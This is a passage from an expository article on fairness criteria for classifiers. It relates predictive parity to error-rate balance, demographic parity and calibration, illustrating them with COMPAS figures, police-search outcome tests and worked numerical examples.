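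Differences in criminal history explain only part of the gap in false positives. Among people who did not reoffend, the odds of a higher-risk label were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants. Adjusting for age, sex, prior offences and the severity of the charge reduced this ratio to 1.7. The gap also remained among people charged with misdemeanours who had few prior offences.

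The argument assumes that a high-risk label leads to a penalty. Chouldechova notes that some risk scores are meant to direct people to support, in which case someone wrongly labelled high-risk may benefit. She also warns that recorded outcomes miss much reoffending. According to FBI figures for 2015, police cleared 46 per cent of violent crimes and 19.4 per cent of property crimes. Unequal policing can therefore distort both the predictive values and the error rates her argument relies on.

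### Demographic parity

Let s be a group's selection rate. Since p × TPR of the group are true positives,

PPV = p × TPR / s

If both groups have the same PPV and the same selection rate, p × TPR must also be the same in both. The TPRs are then inversely proportional to the base rates:

TPR in A / TPR in B = base rate in B / base rate in A

Suppose the classifier selects 200 of the 1,000 people in each group, and 160 of the 200 are actual positives. Both groups have a PPV of 0.80 and a selection rate of 0.20. But group A has 500 actual positives and group B has 200, so the TPRs are 160 / 500 = 0.32 and 160 / 200 = 0.80. The FPRs are 40 / 500 = 0.08 and 40 / 800 = 0.05. If those selected receive loans, a creditworthy applicant is much less likely to get one in group A than in group B, while an applicant who would default is slightly more likely to.

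Demographic parity also limits how high the common PPV can be, because a group cannot have more true positives than it has members of the positive class. If a lender approves 40 per cent of each group, but only 20 per cent of group B belongs to the positive class, at most half of group B's approvals can be right. Predictive parity would then limit group A's PPV to 0.5 as well.

Overall predictive parity rules out demographic parity altogether when base rates differ. A group's positive class consists of the people whom the classifier labels positive correctly and those whom it labels negative wrongly:

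p = s × PPV + (1 − s) × (1 − NPV)

If the selection rate s, PPV and NPV are equal across groups, the base rate p must be equal too. Defrance and De Bie find the same for the two-class case, and Matsui Smola and Smola show that no score satisfies both independence and sufficiency. The conflict remains even with perfect prediction, because a perfect classifier selects each group at its own base rate.

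The equation also gives the size of the gap in selection rates under overall predictive parity:

s in A − s in B = (base rate in A − base rate in B) / (PPV + NPV − 1)

For a classifier that does better than chance, the denominator lies between 0 and 1, so the gap in selection rates is at least as wide as the gap in base rates, and is widest for weak classifiers.

For COMPAS to have the same PPV and NPV for white defendants as for Black defendants (63.0 and 65.0 per cent), it could label only 15.7 per cent of white defendants higher-risk, instead of 34.8 per cent. Their FPR would fall to 9.6 per cent, against 44.8 per cent for Black defendants. Exact overall predictive parity would therefore widen the gap in false positive rates from 21 to 35 percentage points.

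*A Unified View of Group Fairness Tradeoffs Using Partial Information Decomposition* (2024) relates the three criteria using mutual information, a measure of how much information one variable provides about another. Its measure of the predictive parity gap is zero only if PPV and NPV are each equal across groups, so it corresponds to overall predictive parity. Under equalised odds, that gap and the demographic parity gap add up to the mutual information between group membership and the true outcome.

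In the opening example, with groups of equal size, the total is 0.073 bits, with 0.024 in the gap in selection rates and 0.049 in the gap in predictive values. A designer who keeps equalised odds can shift disparity between the two gaps but cannot reduce the total.

### More than two classes

Grazioso and colleagues extend the conflict between separation and sufficiency to any number of classes. They show that the two criteria cannot both hold when two conditions are met. First, the true classes have different frequencies in at least one group than in the population as a whole. Second, the classifier gives at least one label both to some members of that group and to some people from every true class.

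The proof follows one such label, j:

1. By Bayes' rule, the share of true class k among the group's members with label j equals P(Ŷ = j | Y = k) × P(Y = k | group) / P(Ŷ = j | group). Separation allows the first factor to be the same for everyone.
2. Sufficiency makes this share equal to the corresponding share in the whole population.
3. The first factor cancels, which leaves P(Y = k | group) / P(Y = k) = P(Ŷ = j | group) / P(Ŷ = j) for every class k.
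4. The right side does not depend on k, so every class must be more or less common in the group by the same factor. Since the class shares add up to 1, that factor is 1, and the group has the same class frequencies as the population. This contradicts the first condition.

The proof requires that, among people given label j, the share from each true class be equal across groups. Overall predictive parity equalises only the share that truly belongs to class j, so the proposition does not rule it out. A three-class example shows that it can still hold. Group A has 400, 400 and 200 people in classes 1, 2 and 3, and group B has 450, 200 and 350. In both groups, the classifier gives label 1 to everyone in class 1, 20 per cent of class 2 and 40 per cent of class 3.

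| Correct / predicted | Group A | Group B | Precision in both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label 1 | 400 / 560 | 450 / 630 | 0.714 |
| Label 2 | 320 / 320 | 160 / 160 | 1 |
| Label 3 | 120 / 120 | 210 / 210 | 1 |

The classifier satisfies multi-class equalised odds and overall predictive parity, although it makes mistakes and the base rates differ. It does not satisfy sufficiency, because the people wrongly given label 1 include 80 from class 2 and 80 from class 3 in group A, but 40 from class 2 and 140 from class 3 in group B.

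This outcome depends on the changes in classes 2 and 3 happening to keep the number of mistakes under label 1 in proportion to the size of class 1. Slightly different base rates would break the equality. With three classes, the outcome also requires at least one label that is never wrong, leaving aside labels that are always wrong. An auditor should therefore still expect equalised odds and overall predictive parity to conflict in real data.

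Demographic parity is easier to reconcile with the class-by-class condition than with full sufficiency. Suppose that in each of two groups, each of three labels goes to 100 people and is right for 80 of them. In group A, the 20 people wrongly given labels 1, 2 and 3 belong to classes 2, 3 and 1 respectively. In group B, they belong to classes 2, 1 and 2. Both groups have the same selection rate and precision for every label, but group A has 100 people in each class, while group B has 100, 120 and 80 in classes 1, 2 and 3. With equal selection rates, full sufficiency would rule out this difference in class sizes.

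### Which way the gaps run

Chouldechova's identity shows that some rate must differ, but not which group will have the higher one. Camp (2025), in *Algorithmic fairness with monotone likelihood ratios*, answers this for scores that meet two conditions:

- People with the same score have the same chance of a positive outcome in both groups, and that chance rises with the score. Camp calls this monotonic calibration.
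- The higher the score, the more common it is in one group relative to the other. This is the monotone likelihood ratio property.

If both conditions hold and everyone faces the same cut-off, the group with the higher base rate has a higher selection rate, a higher FPR and a lower FNR. Its PPV is at least as high as the other group's, and its NPV is no higher. The PPVs are equal only if, above the cut-off, either the chance of a positive outcome or the relative frequency of scores in the two groups does not vary with the score. The NPVs are equal only if the same is true below the cut-off.

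Camp also proves lower bounds on the ratios between groups. At least one of the two error-rate ratios in the next table must reach its bound, and at least one of the two label ratios must also reach its bound. The last column comes from ProPublica's counts at its cut-off of 5.

| Ratio | Lower bound | COMPAS |
|---|---|---|
| FNR, white to Black | 1.31 (ratio of reoffending rates) | 1.71 |
| FPR, Black to white | 1.25 (ratio of non-reoffending rates) | 1.91 |
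| Share labelled higher-risk, Black to white | 1.31 | 1.69 |
| Share labelled low-risk, white to Black | 1.25 | 1.58 |

COMPAS approximately meets both conditions, and all four of its ratios exceed their bounds. As the theorem implies, Black defendants, the group with the higher recorded base rate, also have the higher PPV and the lower NPV. A single standard applied to a score with the same meaning in both groups would produce the same pattern, so it is unsafe to infer from these gaps, as is usually done, that COMPAS held Black defendants to an easier standard.

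Camp concludes that we can learn very little about unfairness from these metrics where base rates are likely to differ. A thought experiment about error rates supports this. If police in a county arrested many more Black residents for minor offences, the additional low-risk defendants would lower the false positive rate for Black defendants, so unfair policing would make the algorithm look fairer. Even so, Camp warns against treating the theorem as a reason not to check algorithms for harm. The theorem assumes a single cut-off, so separate cut-offs for each group can close some of the gaps.

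### How large the tolerances must be

Real audits accept small differences, so an exact impossibility may not matter much in practice. To see how much room a tolerance creates, Bell and colleagues counted the combinations of FPR, FNR and PPV, in whole percentage points, that satisfy the identity in both groups. With no tolerance, solutions existed only where base rates were equal. Raising the tolerance from 0 to 10 points increased the count from 3,640 to 199,314. The counts depend on the grid, but the growth is not just an artefact of it. With a tolerance of 5 points, they found solutions for base-rate gaps of up to 10 points and sometimes 20.

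They then looked for such solutions in five datasets on exam results, loans, diabetes and American census records. For each of 32 combinations of a task and a sensitive attribute, they used an optimisation program to look for a set of people to label positive that would give a PPV of at most 70 per cent and similar FPRs, FNRs and PPVs across groups. All but three combinations had a solution for at least one number of people selected.

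The size of the base-rate gap does not predict these failures well. There was no solution by sex for results in a Ukrainian-language exam, although the base rates were only 6 points apart (4.3 and 10.7 per cent). For travel time by race, there were solutions when 5 to 55 per cent of people were selected, even though the lowest and highest base rates were 21 points apart (48.5 and 69.2 per cent).

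The odds formula helps to explain why. Let Ω be the larger base-rate odds divided by the smaller. If TPR and FPR are equal, the PPV gap is widest when the two PPVs lie symmetrically around 0.5, and it then equals

(√Ω − 1) / (√Ω + 1)

This gives a maximum of 24 points for the exam and 21 for travel time. Base rates of 1 and 2 per cent allow a gap of 17 points. The conflict can therefore be severe for rare outcomes even when the base rates look close. This fits the finding by Bell and colleagues that there are the most solutions when both base rates are near 50 per cent.

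The experiments by Bell and colleagues show that suitable selections exist, but the optimisation program was given the true outcomes, so the results do not show that a trained model would make such a selection. Bell and colleagues leave finding such a model to future work.

They also conclude that selecting fewer people makes fair selections easier to find, because a shorter list usually has a higher PPV. Part of this advantage comes from measuring gaps in percentage points. If a lender approves 2 per cent of group A and 2 per cent of group B, with a PPV of 0.80 in both, the TPR is 3.2 per cent in A and 8 per cent in B, and the FPR is 0.8 per cent in A and 0.5 per cent in B. Every gap is below 5 points, but a creditworthy applicant in group B is 2.5 times as likely to get a loan as one in group A.

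COMPAS offers a more demanding test because it labels so many people higher-risk. If the white defendants' rates are held fixed, the PPV, TPR and FPR for Black defendants can all be within just under 5 points of them. The Black defendants' rates would be about 64, 47 and 28 per cent, against 59, 52 and 23 per cent for white defendants. The difference in base rates made some imbalance unavoidable, but it did not require a 21-point gap in false positive rates.

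That compromise ignores the low-risk label. Its NPV for Black defendants would fall to 56 per cent, and the gap in NPV would grow from 6 points to 15. Requiring overall predictive parity therefore demands a larger tolerance. Suppose PPV, NPV, TPR and FPR must all agree across groups within ε. For one of the groups, let J = TPR − FPR and K = PPV + NPV − 1, and let D be the difference between the base rates. For a classifier that does better than chance:

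1. Differences in error rates of up to ε change the selection rate by at most ε, and the base-rate gap itself changes it by J × D. The selection rates therefore differ by at most ε + J × D.
2. Differences in predictive values of up to ε can account for at most ε of the gap in base rates, and the difference in selection rates can account for at most K times its own size.
3. Together these give D ≤ ε + K × (ε + J × D), so ε ≥ D × (1 − J × K) / (1 + K).

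The tolerance must be at least the whole base-rate gap for a classifier no better than chance, where J and K are zero, and can be zero for a perfect classifier, where both are 1. With the white defendants' COMPAS rates, the tolerance must be at least 8.5 points, and 9 is enough. The base rates differ by 12 points, so at this level of accuracy at least one of the four rates must differ between the groups by most of that amount.

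### Changing the base rates

All of these results treat the base rates as fixed. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (Penn and Patty, 2026) considers cases in which people choose whether to comply with a rule, taking into account the consequences of classification. For example, if a tax authority raises the fine for people it classifies as evaders, some of them may start to pay, which would lower the base rate of evasion.

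The solution has two stages. The institution first equalises TPR and FPR across groups by randomly changing some classifications. It then adjusts the rewards or penalties attached to each classification, separately for each group, until the same share of each group complies. Base rates and error rates are then equal across groups, so equalised odds, predictive parity and demographic parity all hold.

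The drawback is that two people with the same classification may face different fines or receive different benefits because they belong to different groups. Penn and Patty compare this with fines that depend on income, but do not recommend it as a general remedy. They also identify a broad set of circumstances in which the institution can satisfy both criteria with the same stakes for everyone. The approach requires an outcome that people can control and an institution that knows how each group responds to incentives. It could apply to tax compliance, but it would not help a hospital whose patient groups have different rates of an inherited disease.

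## How predictive parity relates to calibration

Many classifiers give each person a score, such as a 70 per cent chance of repaying a loan, and then compare the score with a threshold to produce a label. Calibration concerns the scores, while predictive parity concerns the labels. A score can be perfectly calibrated in every group and still produce labels that fail predictive parity, even if the same threshold is used for everyone.

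### From scores to predictive values

If a score is calibrated within groups, a share s of the people in each group who receive score s belongs to the positive class. Of 50 people with a score of 0.9, for example, 45 are positive. The scores of everyone at or above the threshold therefore add up to the number of correct positive labels, and dividing by the number of people labelled gives

PPV = average score of the people at or above the threshold

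The NPV is likewise 1 minus the average score of the people below the threshold. These averages depend on how the scores are spread, which can differ between groups. Here is an example with a threshold of 0.5:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People with a score of 0.9 | 50, of whom 45 are positive | 10, of whom 9 are positive |
| People with a score of 0.6 | 50, of whom 30 are positive | 90, of whom 54 are positive |
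| PPV | 75 / 100 = 0.75 | 63 / 100 = 0.63 |

The PPV ratio is 0.84. Each score is equally reliable in both groups, but the positive label is less reliable in group B because a larger share of the people who receive it score just above the threshold.

Equal PPVs can also come from a badly calibrated score. Suppose that in each group 50 people score 0.9 and 50 score 0.6, and all are predicted positive. In group A, 45 and 30 of them are actually positive, which matches the scores. In group B, the numbers are 38 and 37. The PPV is 0.75 in both groups, so predictive parity holds, but people in group B who score 0.9 are barely more likely to be positive than those who score 0.6. This will mislead anyone who sees the scores for group B, but not someone who sees only the predicted label.

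"Calibration" also has a weaker meaning, which Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt (2018) call sufficiency and distinguish from calibration in *The implicit fairness criterion of unconstrained learning*. Sufficiency requires only that people with the same score have the same chance of a positive outcome in every group, even if that chance doesn't equal the score. COMPAS scores are not probabilities, so anyone who calls COMPAS "calibrated" must mean sufficiency.

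DiCiccio, Hsu and colleagues (2023), in *Detection and Mitigation of Algorithmic Bias via Predictive Parity*, call this weaker condition "predictive parity". The example in the table passes their test but fails Chouldechova's. Neher and Wolfson (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance in Clinical Risk*, list predictive parity and calibration within groups as separate criteria, as Garg and colleagues do.

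DiCiccio and colleagues also point out a loophole in the weaker condition. If a lender's algorithm gives every man a default score below 0.5 and every woman a score above it, no man and woman share a score, so the condition holds whatever their default rates. They therefore also require that people with a higher score in one group have a higher outcome rate than people with a lower score in the other. Strict calibration avoids this loophole because it fixes the outcome rate at every score.

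If the score takes only two values, one on each side of the threshold, the label carries the same information as the score, so overall predictive parity is equivalent to sufficiency. With more values, a calibrated score gives equal PPVs exactly when the average score above the threshold is the same in both groups, as happens when the scores there have the same distribution. PPVs that are equal at one threshold may differ at another. At the lowest threshold, everyone gets the positive label and the PPV equals the base rate, so no score can give equal PPVs at every threshold if base rates differ. *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* (2026) therefore starts from group-calibrated scores and adds sufficiency of the final decisions as a further constraint.

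An auditor who has the scores can split a PPV gap into two parts:

PPV gap = gap in average scores above the threshold + gap in calibration errors

A group's calibration error is its PPV minus its average score above the threshold. In the table, the whole 12-point PPV gap comes from the average scores, so recalibrating the model would not reduce it. A gap in calibration errors would instead mean that the scores overstate or understate the actual outcome rate by different amounts in the two groups. For a score like COMPAS that is not a probability, the auditor can first replace each score with the outcome rate among everyone who received it.

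### Why success rates do not reveal the threshold

People usually read a PPV ratio as a sign of which group faced the stricter standard. This reading goes back to the economist Gary Becker, who proposed comparing success rates as an "outcome test" for discrimination.

The success rate is an average over everyone beyond the threshold, so it can differ between groups even when the same threshold applies to both. Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2016), in *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination*, illustrate this with police searches. Suppose that white drivers have either a 1 or a 75 per cent chance of carrying contraband, and Black drivers either a 1 or a 50 per cent chance. Officers search anyone whose chance is at least 10 per cent, regardless of race. Searches then succeed 75 per cent of the time for white drivers and 50 per cent for Black drivers, so the outcome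 test wrongly indicates discrimination. Economists call this problem infra-marginality, because the average includes people well inside the margin.

*Choosing an algorithmic fairness metric for an online marketplace* (2022) applies the same argument to hiring. How well hires perform depends on the employer's standard and on how qualifications are distributed in each group, which an auditor usually cannot observe.

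Positive predictive values and selection rates together do not always show which group faces discrimination. Simoiu and colleagues describe two situations in which officers search 71 per cent of "red" drivers and 64 per cent of "blue" drivers, and find contraband in 39 and 44 per cent of those searches. In the first, the search threshold is 30 per cent for red drivers and 35 per cent for blue drivers, so red drivers face discrimination. In the second, the thresholds are 30 and 25 per cent, so blue drivers do. The statistics are identical because the spread of risk among blue drivers differs between the two situations. In the second, officers can tell guilty and innocent blue drivers apart more easily, which raises the success rate of those searches despite the lower threshold.

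Simoiu and colleagues built a statistical model to estimate the thresholds themselves and applied it to 4.5 million traffic stops by the 100 largest local police departments in North Carolina between 2009 and 2014. Here, a search corresponds to a positive label, and the PPV is the share of searches that find contraband.

| Drivers | Share searched | Searches that found contraband | Estimated threshold (95% interval) |
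|---|---|---|---|
| White | 3.1% | 32% | 15% (14 to 16) |
| Black | 5.4% | 29% | 7% (3 to 10) |
| Hispanic | 4.1% | 19% | 6% (5 to 8) |
| Asian | 1.7% | 26% | 13% (11 to 16) |

The success rates are a poor guide to the thresholds. With white drivers as the reference group, the PPV ratio for Black drivers is 0.91, well inside the usual band, although officers apparently searched Black drivers at less than half the level of suspicion they required for white drivers. The ratio for Asian drivers is lower, at 0.81, but their estimated threshold is close to that of white drivers.

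If the model is right, the outcome test identified the wrong group as the target of bias in Raleigh. Searches found contraband on 16 per cent of the Black drivers searched and 13 per cent of the white drivers, which under the test indicates bias against white drivers. But the estimated search thresholds were lower for Black drivers, at 6 per cent compared with 9 per cent for white drivers. A plausible reason for the discrepancy is that more of the Black drivers had contraband in plain view. Their stops were three times as likely to lead to a search prompted by an officer seeing something suspicious. Those easy cases raise the average success rate but don't show what threshold officers applied in borderline cases.

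The reliability of these thresholds depends on the model. Each combination of race and department has three unknowns, the threshold and two numbers describing the spread of risk, but only two observed rates. To estimate all three, the researchers assumed that each spread combines one component for race with one for department. The model passed a sensible check, finding little "discrimination" by day of the week or season. But the records do not include the offence an officer suspected, and officers might reasonably need less evidence to search for cocaine than for marijuana. Gaebler and Goel (2024), in *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination*, also acknowledge that this approach is sensitive to the model's exact form.

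Gaebler and Goel offer a simpler alternative, which reports discrimination only if the selection rate and the success rate agree. In lending, a group must have both a lower approval rate and a higher repayment rate. The proof assumes the monotone likelihood ratio property, as Camp's theorem does, so under a common threshold the group with the higher base rate has approval and repayment rates at least as high as the other group's. Suppose a group has fewer approvals but more repayments:

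1. If its base rate is the higher one, a common threshold would have given it at least as many approvals. Only a stricter threshold can explain the shortfall.
2. If its base rate is the lower one, a common threshold would have given it no better a repayment rate. Only a stricter threshold can explain the surplus.

The property rules out cases like the second situation with red and blue drivers, where one group's risks are much more spread out. Gaebler and Goel found that it held approximately in data on loans, bar exams, COMPAS and police stops. In simulations based on those data, the combined test was almost always right when it indicated discrimination, while the ordinary outcome test often indicated bias against the group that decision makers had favoured.

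They then examined 2.8 million stops made in 2022 by 56 Californian police agencies. The combined test indicated that 33 agencies discriminated against Black people and 32 against Hispanic people. The ordinary outcome test indicated that about a third of the agencies searched white people on weaker evidence than they required for Black people, which conflicts with most other research on police searches.

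A PPV ratio is more informative when reported with selection rates. In the COMPAS data, Black defendants received the higher-risk label more often, and the label was also correct more often for them. A test that combines PPVs with selection rates is inconclusive when both are higher for the same group. But an auditor seldom needs to infer an algorithm's threshold, because it is written in the code. DiCiccio and colleagues recommend testing whether people just above the threshold have the same outcome rate in each group.

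### What calibration rules out

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved an impossibility theorem about the scores themselves, with no threshold. They considered three conditions:

- **Calibration within groups**, as defined above.
- **Balance for the positive class:** people who are truly positive have the same average score in both groups.
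- **Balance for the negative class:** people who are truly negative have the same average score in both groups.

All three conditions can hold together only if the groups have equal base rates or prediction is perfect. Let p be a group's base rate, x the average score of its positive members and y the average score of its negative members.

1. Calibration makes the total score at each value equal to the number of positive people there. Adding over all values, the group's average score equals p.
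2. The average score is also a weighted average of x and y, so px + (1 − p)y = p.
3. Rearranging gives y = p(1 − x + y).
4. The balance conditions make x and y the same in both groups. If the equation holds for two different values of p, then 1 − x + y must be zero, and so must y. Hence x = 1 and y = 0.
5. Scores lie between 0 and 1, so every positive person has a score of 1 and every negative person a score of 0.

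If the base rates are equal, there is only one equation, and many scores satisfy it. The simplest assigns everyone the base rate, which satisfies all three fairness conditions but does not distinguish one person from another.

Step 3 also measures the conflict. Let d = x − y, the distance between the two average scores. For a calibrated score, d equals the share of the variation in outcomes that the score explains. The equation becomes y = p(1 − d), and x is larger by d. If the score works equally well in both groups, so that d is the same, then

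gap in x = gap in y = (1 − d) × gap in base rates

If base rates differ by 12 points, as in the COMPAS data, and d = 0.2, the group with the higher base rate would score 9.6 points higher on average than the other group, among both positives and negatives.

The theorem resembles Chouldechova's identity, which links PPV to the error rates, but it concerns different quantities. Balance compares average scores and does not look at error rates at a threshold. The example of equalised odds from the previous section shows how far apart the two can be. Its classifier had a TPR of 0.8 and an FPR of 0.2 in both groups, with base rates of 0.5 and 0.2. Suppose it also reports a score equal to the outcome rate among people in the same group with the same label:

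| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Score of people labelled positive (the PPV) | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Score of people labelled negative | 0.20 | 0.06 |
| Average score of positive people | 0.68 | 0.41 |
| Average score of negative people | 0.32 | 0.15 |

The score is calibrated, a single threshold of 0.4 reproduces the labels, and the labels satisfy equalised odds. Both balance conditions fail, as the theorem implies, and predictive parity fails too. *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) studies this kind of arrangement, in which a rational decision maker receives calibrated scores, ignores group membership and still makes decisions with equal error rates, usually with some loss of accuracy.

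Kleinberg and colleagues note that their theorem also covers two-class labels, if each label counts as a score with a single value. The theorem then reduces to the conflict between overall predictive parity and equalised odds.

Their approximate version allows each equality a relative error of ε. Either the base rates then differ by at most f(ε), or positive people have an average score of at least 1 − f(ε) in both groups, where

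f(ε) = √ε × max(1, 3√ε + 0.75)

With a tolerance of 1 per cent, f is 0.105, so base rates must be within 10.5 percentage points of each other, or people in the positive class must have an average score of at least 0.895. With a tolerance of 5 per cent, f is 0.32, which excludes few realistic cases. The formula shows that approximate fairness requires nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect prediction, but it is too loose to use for setting a tolerance in an audit.

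### Keeping calibration and one error constraint

Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues (2017), in *On Fairness and Calibration*, asked what remains possible if a designer insists on calibration and gives up one of the balance conditions. They treat y as a generalised false positive rate and 1 − x as a generalised false negative rate. For a calibrated score, the equation in step 2 fixes the ratio between them:

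(1 − x) / y = (1 − p) / p

On a graph of the two rates, each group's calibrated scores lie on a straight line through the origin, with a slope that depends on the group's base rate. If the base rates differ, the lines meet only at the origin, where prediction is perfect. A designer can still equalise one of the rates, or one weighted sum of them, across groups by choosing a suitable point on each group's line.

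Pleiss and colleagues assume that the scores are already as good as the data permit, so they can equalise the groups only by making the better-served group's scores worse. Their algorithm picks some of that group's members at random and replaces their scores with the group's base rate. The scores remain calibrated. Pleiss and colleagues prove that no other method achieves the same equality with fewer errors.

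The cost can be severe. Take groups with base rates of 0.5 and 0.2 and calibrated scores with d = 0.4 in both. To equalise the generalised false negative rates, the algorithm has to withhold the scores of 90 per cent of group A:

| | Group A before | Group A after | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score of positive people | 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Average score of negative people | 0.30 | 0.48 | 0.12 |

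The gap for people in the positive class disappears, while the gap for people in the negative class doubles from 0.18 to 0.36. Predictive parity is no more assured, because nine in ten members of group A now have a score of 0.5, so they all fall on the same side of any threshold.

Equalising the false positive rates instead is impossible in this example. Group B's rate would have to rise from 0.12 to 0.30, but with a calibrated score it cannot exceed the base rate of 0.2.

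Pleiss and colleagues found the same problem with COMPAS. Matching the generalised false positive rates would have required scores for white defendants that were worse than giving each of them the base rate. With the base rates in ProPublica's counts, the match is possible only if the score explains at least 23 per cent of the variation in reoffending among Black defendants. On census data, they could equalise false negatives between women and men, but the gap in false positives grew. Only a heart disease dataset needed little change, and a weighted sum of the two error rates was nearly equal there from the start. The researchers advise choosing either calibration or equal error rates in most cases, and improving the data for the group on which the model performs worse.

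### Why ordinary training favours calibration

Ordinary training often produces scores that are calibrated within groups. Training reduces a model's loss, a measure of how far its scores are from the outcomes. If 70 per cent of the women with a score of 0.6 turn out to be positive, the model can reduce its loss by raising their scores, provided that its inputs distinguish these women from the men with the same score.

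Liu and colleagues turned this intuition into a bound. For squared error, the average calibration gap satisfies

calibration gap ≤ 4 × √(excess loss)

The excess loss is the difference between the model's loss and that of the best possible score, which uses both the inputs and group membership. The same bound holds for the sufficiency gap. The bound is loose in practice. Guaranteeing an average gap of at most 0.05 would require an excess loss below 0.00016, and nobody can measure the excess loss directly because the best possible loss is unknown. Liu and colleagues also proved that the square root in the bound is unavoidable in the worst case.

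Their experiments are more persuasive than the size of the bound. They trained logistic regressions on the Adult census data and compared groups' outcome rates in each tenth of the score range. When the inputs included race and sex, the scores were close to calibrated across both race and sex groups. Leaving out the group variable made calibration only slightly worse, and the confidence intervals still overlapped everywhere. More training data reduced the sufficiency gap but not the separation gap, which is the average difference in scores between people in different groups who have the same outcome.

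Their theory predicts a persistent separation gap. They prove that the best possible score has a separation gap at least as large as the variation in base rates multiplied by the unpredictable share of the variation in outcomes. This bound has the same form as the (1 − d) formula above.

The result does not extend to predictive parity. As a model approaches the best possible score, its calibration errors shrink to zero, and the PPV gap approaches the difference between the groups' average scores above the threshold. More data can make that difference larger or smaller. A calibrated model can also be a poor one, since a score that gives all members of a group their base rate is perfectly calibrated.

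According to Liu and colleagues, the favourable case requires a sufficiently flexible model, enough data, and inputs that roughly predict group membership. Small subgroups may lack all three. *Multiaccuracy and Multicalibration via Proxy Groups* (2025) describes two stronger guarantees that cover a collection of possibly overlapping groups. Multiaccuracy limits the average difference between scores and outcomes in each group. Multicalibration also requires the scores to be approximately calibrated in each group. This matters for PPV because a multiaccurate score can be too high above the threshold and too low below it, with the errors cancelling. An auditor can expect each subgroup's PPV to match its average score above the threshold only under multicalibration.

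### Calibration with more than two classes

A classifier with several classes gives each person a score for each class and usually predicts the class with the highest score. "Confidence" here means the score of the predicted class. *Top-label calibration and multiclass-to-binary reductions* (Gupta and Ramdas, 2021) compares several definitions of calibration for such a model.

| Type | What must equal the stated score |
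|---|---|
| Confidence calibration | The share of correct predictions among everyone with that confidence, whatever class the model predicted |
| Top-label calibration | The share of correct predictions among people with that confidence and the same predicted class |
| Class-wise calibration | For each class, the share who belong to it among people with that score for it, whether or not the model predicted it |
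| Canonical calibration | The shares of all the true classes among people with the same full list of scores |

Top-label calibration is the version relevant to class-by-class PPV. If it holds within each group, a group's PPV for a class equals the model's average confidence across the group's members who receive that label. Infra-marginality can therefore recur in each class separately. If the average confidence of "urgent" labels is lower in one group than in another, that group's PPV for "urgent" will be lower by the same amount.

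Confidence calibration is much more popular, but it can hide large disparities, as can pooled precision. In an example from Gupta and Ramdas, a model's confidence is always 0.6. It predicts disease 1 for half the patients and is right for 20 per cent of them, and it predicts disease 2 for the other half and is right for all of them. It is therefore right for 60 per cent of patients overall, which makes it confidence-calibrated. If the two accuracies were swapped in a second group, the model would be confidence-calibrated in both groups, even though its predictions of disease 1 would be right five times as often in the second.

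Gupta and Ramdas found a milder version in practice when they tested an image classifier with ten classes. Among predictions with a confidence between 0.5 and 0.6, accuracy was close to the average confidence of 0.545. But within that range, accuracy was about 20 per cent for predictions of one class and about 90 per cent for predictions of another. Across four such models, the top-label calibration error was often two or three times the confidence calibration error.

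Class-wise calibration comes closer to what an auditor of PPV needs, but it mixes people who received a label with people who did not. The survey *Classifier Calibration* (2021) contrasts the score lists (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) and (0.4, 0.6, 0.0). Both give class 1 a score of 0.4, but only the first leads to a prediction of class 1. Class-wise calibration requires that 40 per cent of the people with these two score lists, taken together, belong to class 1. This still permits 20 per cent of one group and 60 per cent of the other. The problem cannot arise for scores above 0.5, because a class with such a score is always predicted. An auditor who knows only that a model is class-wise calibrated in each group should therefore check the PPV of low-confidence labels directly.

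Of the four types of calibration, only canonical calibration also covers which classes people actually belong to when the prediction is wrong. Full sufficiency adds this same information to overall predictive parity. Gupta and Ramdas consider canonical calibration infeasible to achieve or verify with even four or five classes, because too few people share the same list of scores.

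## Deciding whether predictive parity is the right criterion

When base rates differ, an organisation can rarely equalise predictive values, error rates and selection rates all at once, so it has to decide which inequality matters most. That decision can be difficult. In an invented hiring process, for example, a thousand people from each of two groups apply for a job, and 500 applicants from group A and 200 from group B would do it well.

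| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Suitable applicants hired | 425 of 500 | 140 of 200 |
| Unsuitable applicants hired | 125 of 500 | 120 of 800 |
| Hires who prove unsuitable | 125 of 550 (23%) | 120 of 260 (46%) |
| Suitable applicants rejected | 75 of 500 (15%) | 60 of 200 (30%) |

A customer who sees only the people hired will correctly notice that the share of mistakes is twice as high in group B, and may conclude that the company held that group to an easier standard. A suitable applicant from group B is also right that they face twice the risk of rejection, and may conclude that the company held the group to a harder standard.

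Addressing either complaint makes the other worse. If the company hired from group B at group A's rates, it would take on 170 suitable and 200 unsuitable people, and the share of mistakes among group B hires would rise from 46 to 54 per cent. If it set a stricter standard for group B until only 23 per cent of hires were mistakes, it would turn away even more of its suitable applicants, unless it found better information about the group's applicants.

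We can't tell from the figures whether the company discriminates. Under the conditions of Camp's theorem, a single cut-off would produce gaps in all these directions just because group A has the higher base rate. Deliberately marking down group B's applicants could produce them too.

### Why a label should carry the same weight for everyone

The argument for predictive parity is based on what someone acting on a label needs to know. A judge who sees "high risk" wants to know how likely the defendant is to reoffend, which the PPV estimates. The false positive rate does not, because it is calculated among people who did not reoffend, and the judge cannot identify them in advance. Northpointe defended COMPAS on these grounds. If 80 per cent of those labelled high risk reoffended in one group and 60 per cent in another, a judge who read the label the same way for everyone would overestimate the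 second group's risk. If the judge knew about the gap, they would have a reason to take race into account.

A perfect classifier also satisfies predictive parity, since all its predictive values are 100 per cent. This is an advantage over demographic parity, which a perfect classifier fails whenever base rates differ, but not over equalised odds, which a perfect classifier satisfies too.

Long (2020) argues in *Fairness in machine learning* that unequal false positive rates are not unfair in themselves. In Long's example, a teacher grades 30 papers in each of two course sections. In section 1, 10 papers deserve a B and 20 deserve an A, and in section 2 the numbers are reversed. The teacher's Bs are right 80 per cent of the time in both sections. Section 1 gets 10 Bs, of which 2 are wrong, so 10 per cent of its A-worthy papers receive a B. Section 2 gets 20 Bs, of which 4 are wrong, so 40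 per cent of its A-worthy papers receive a B.

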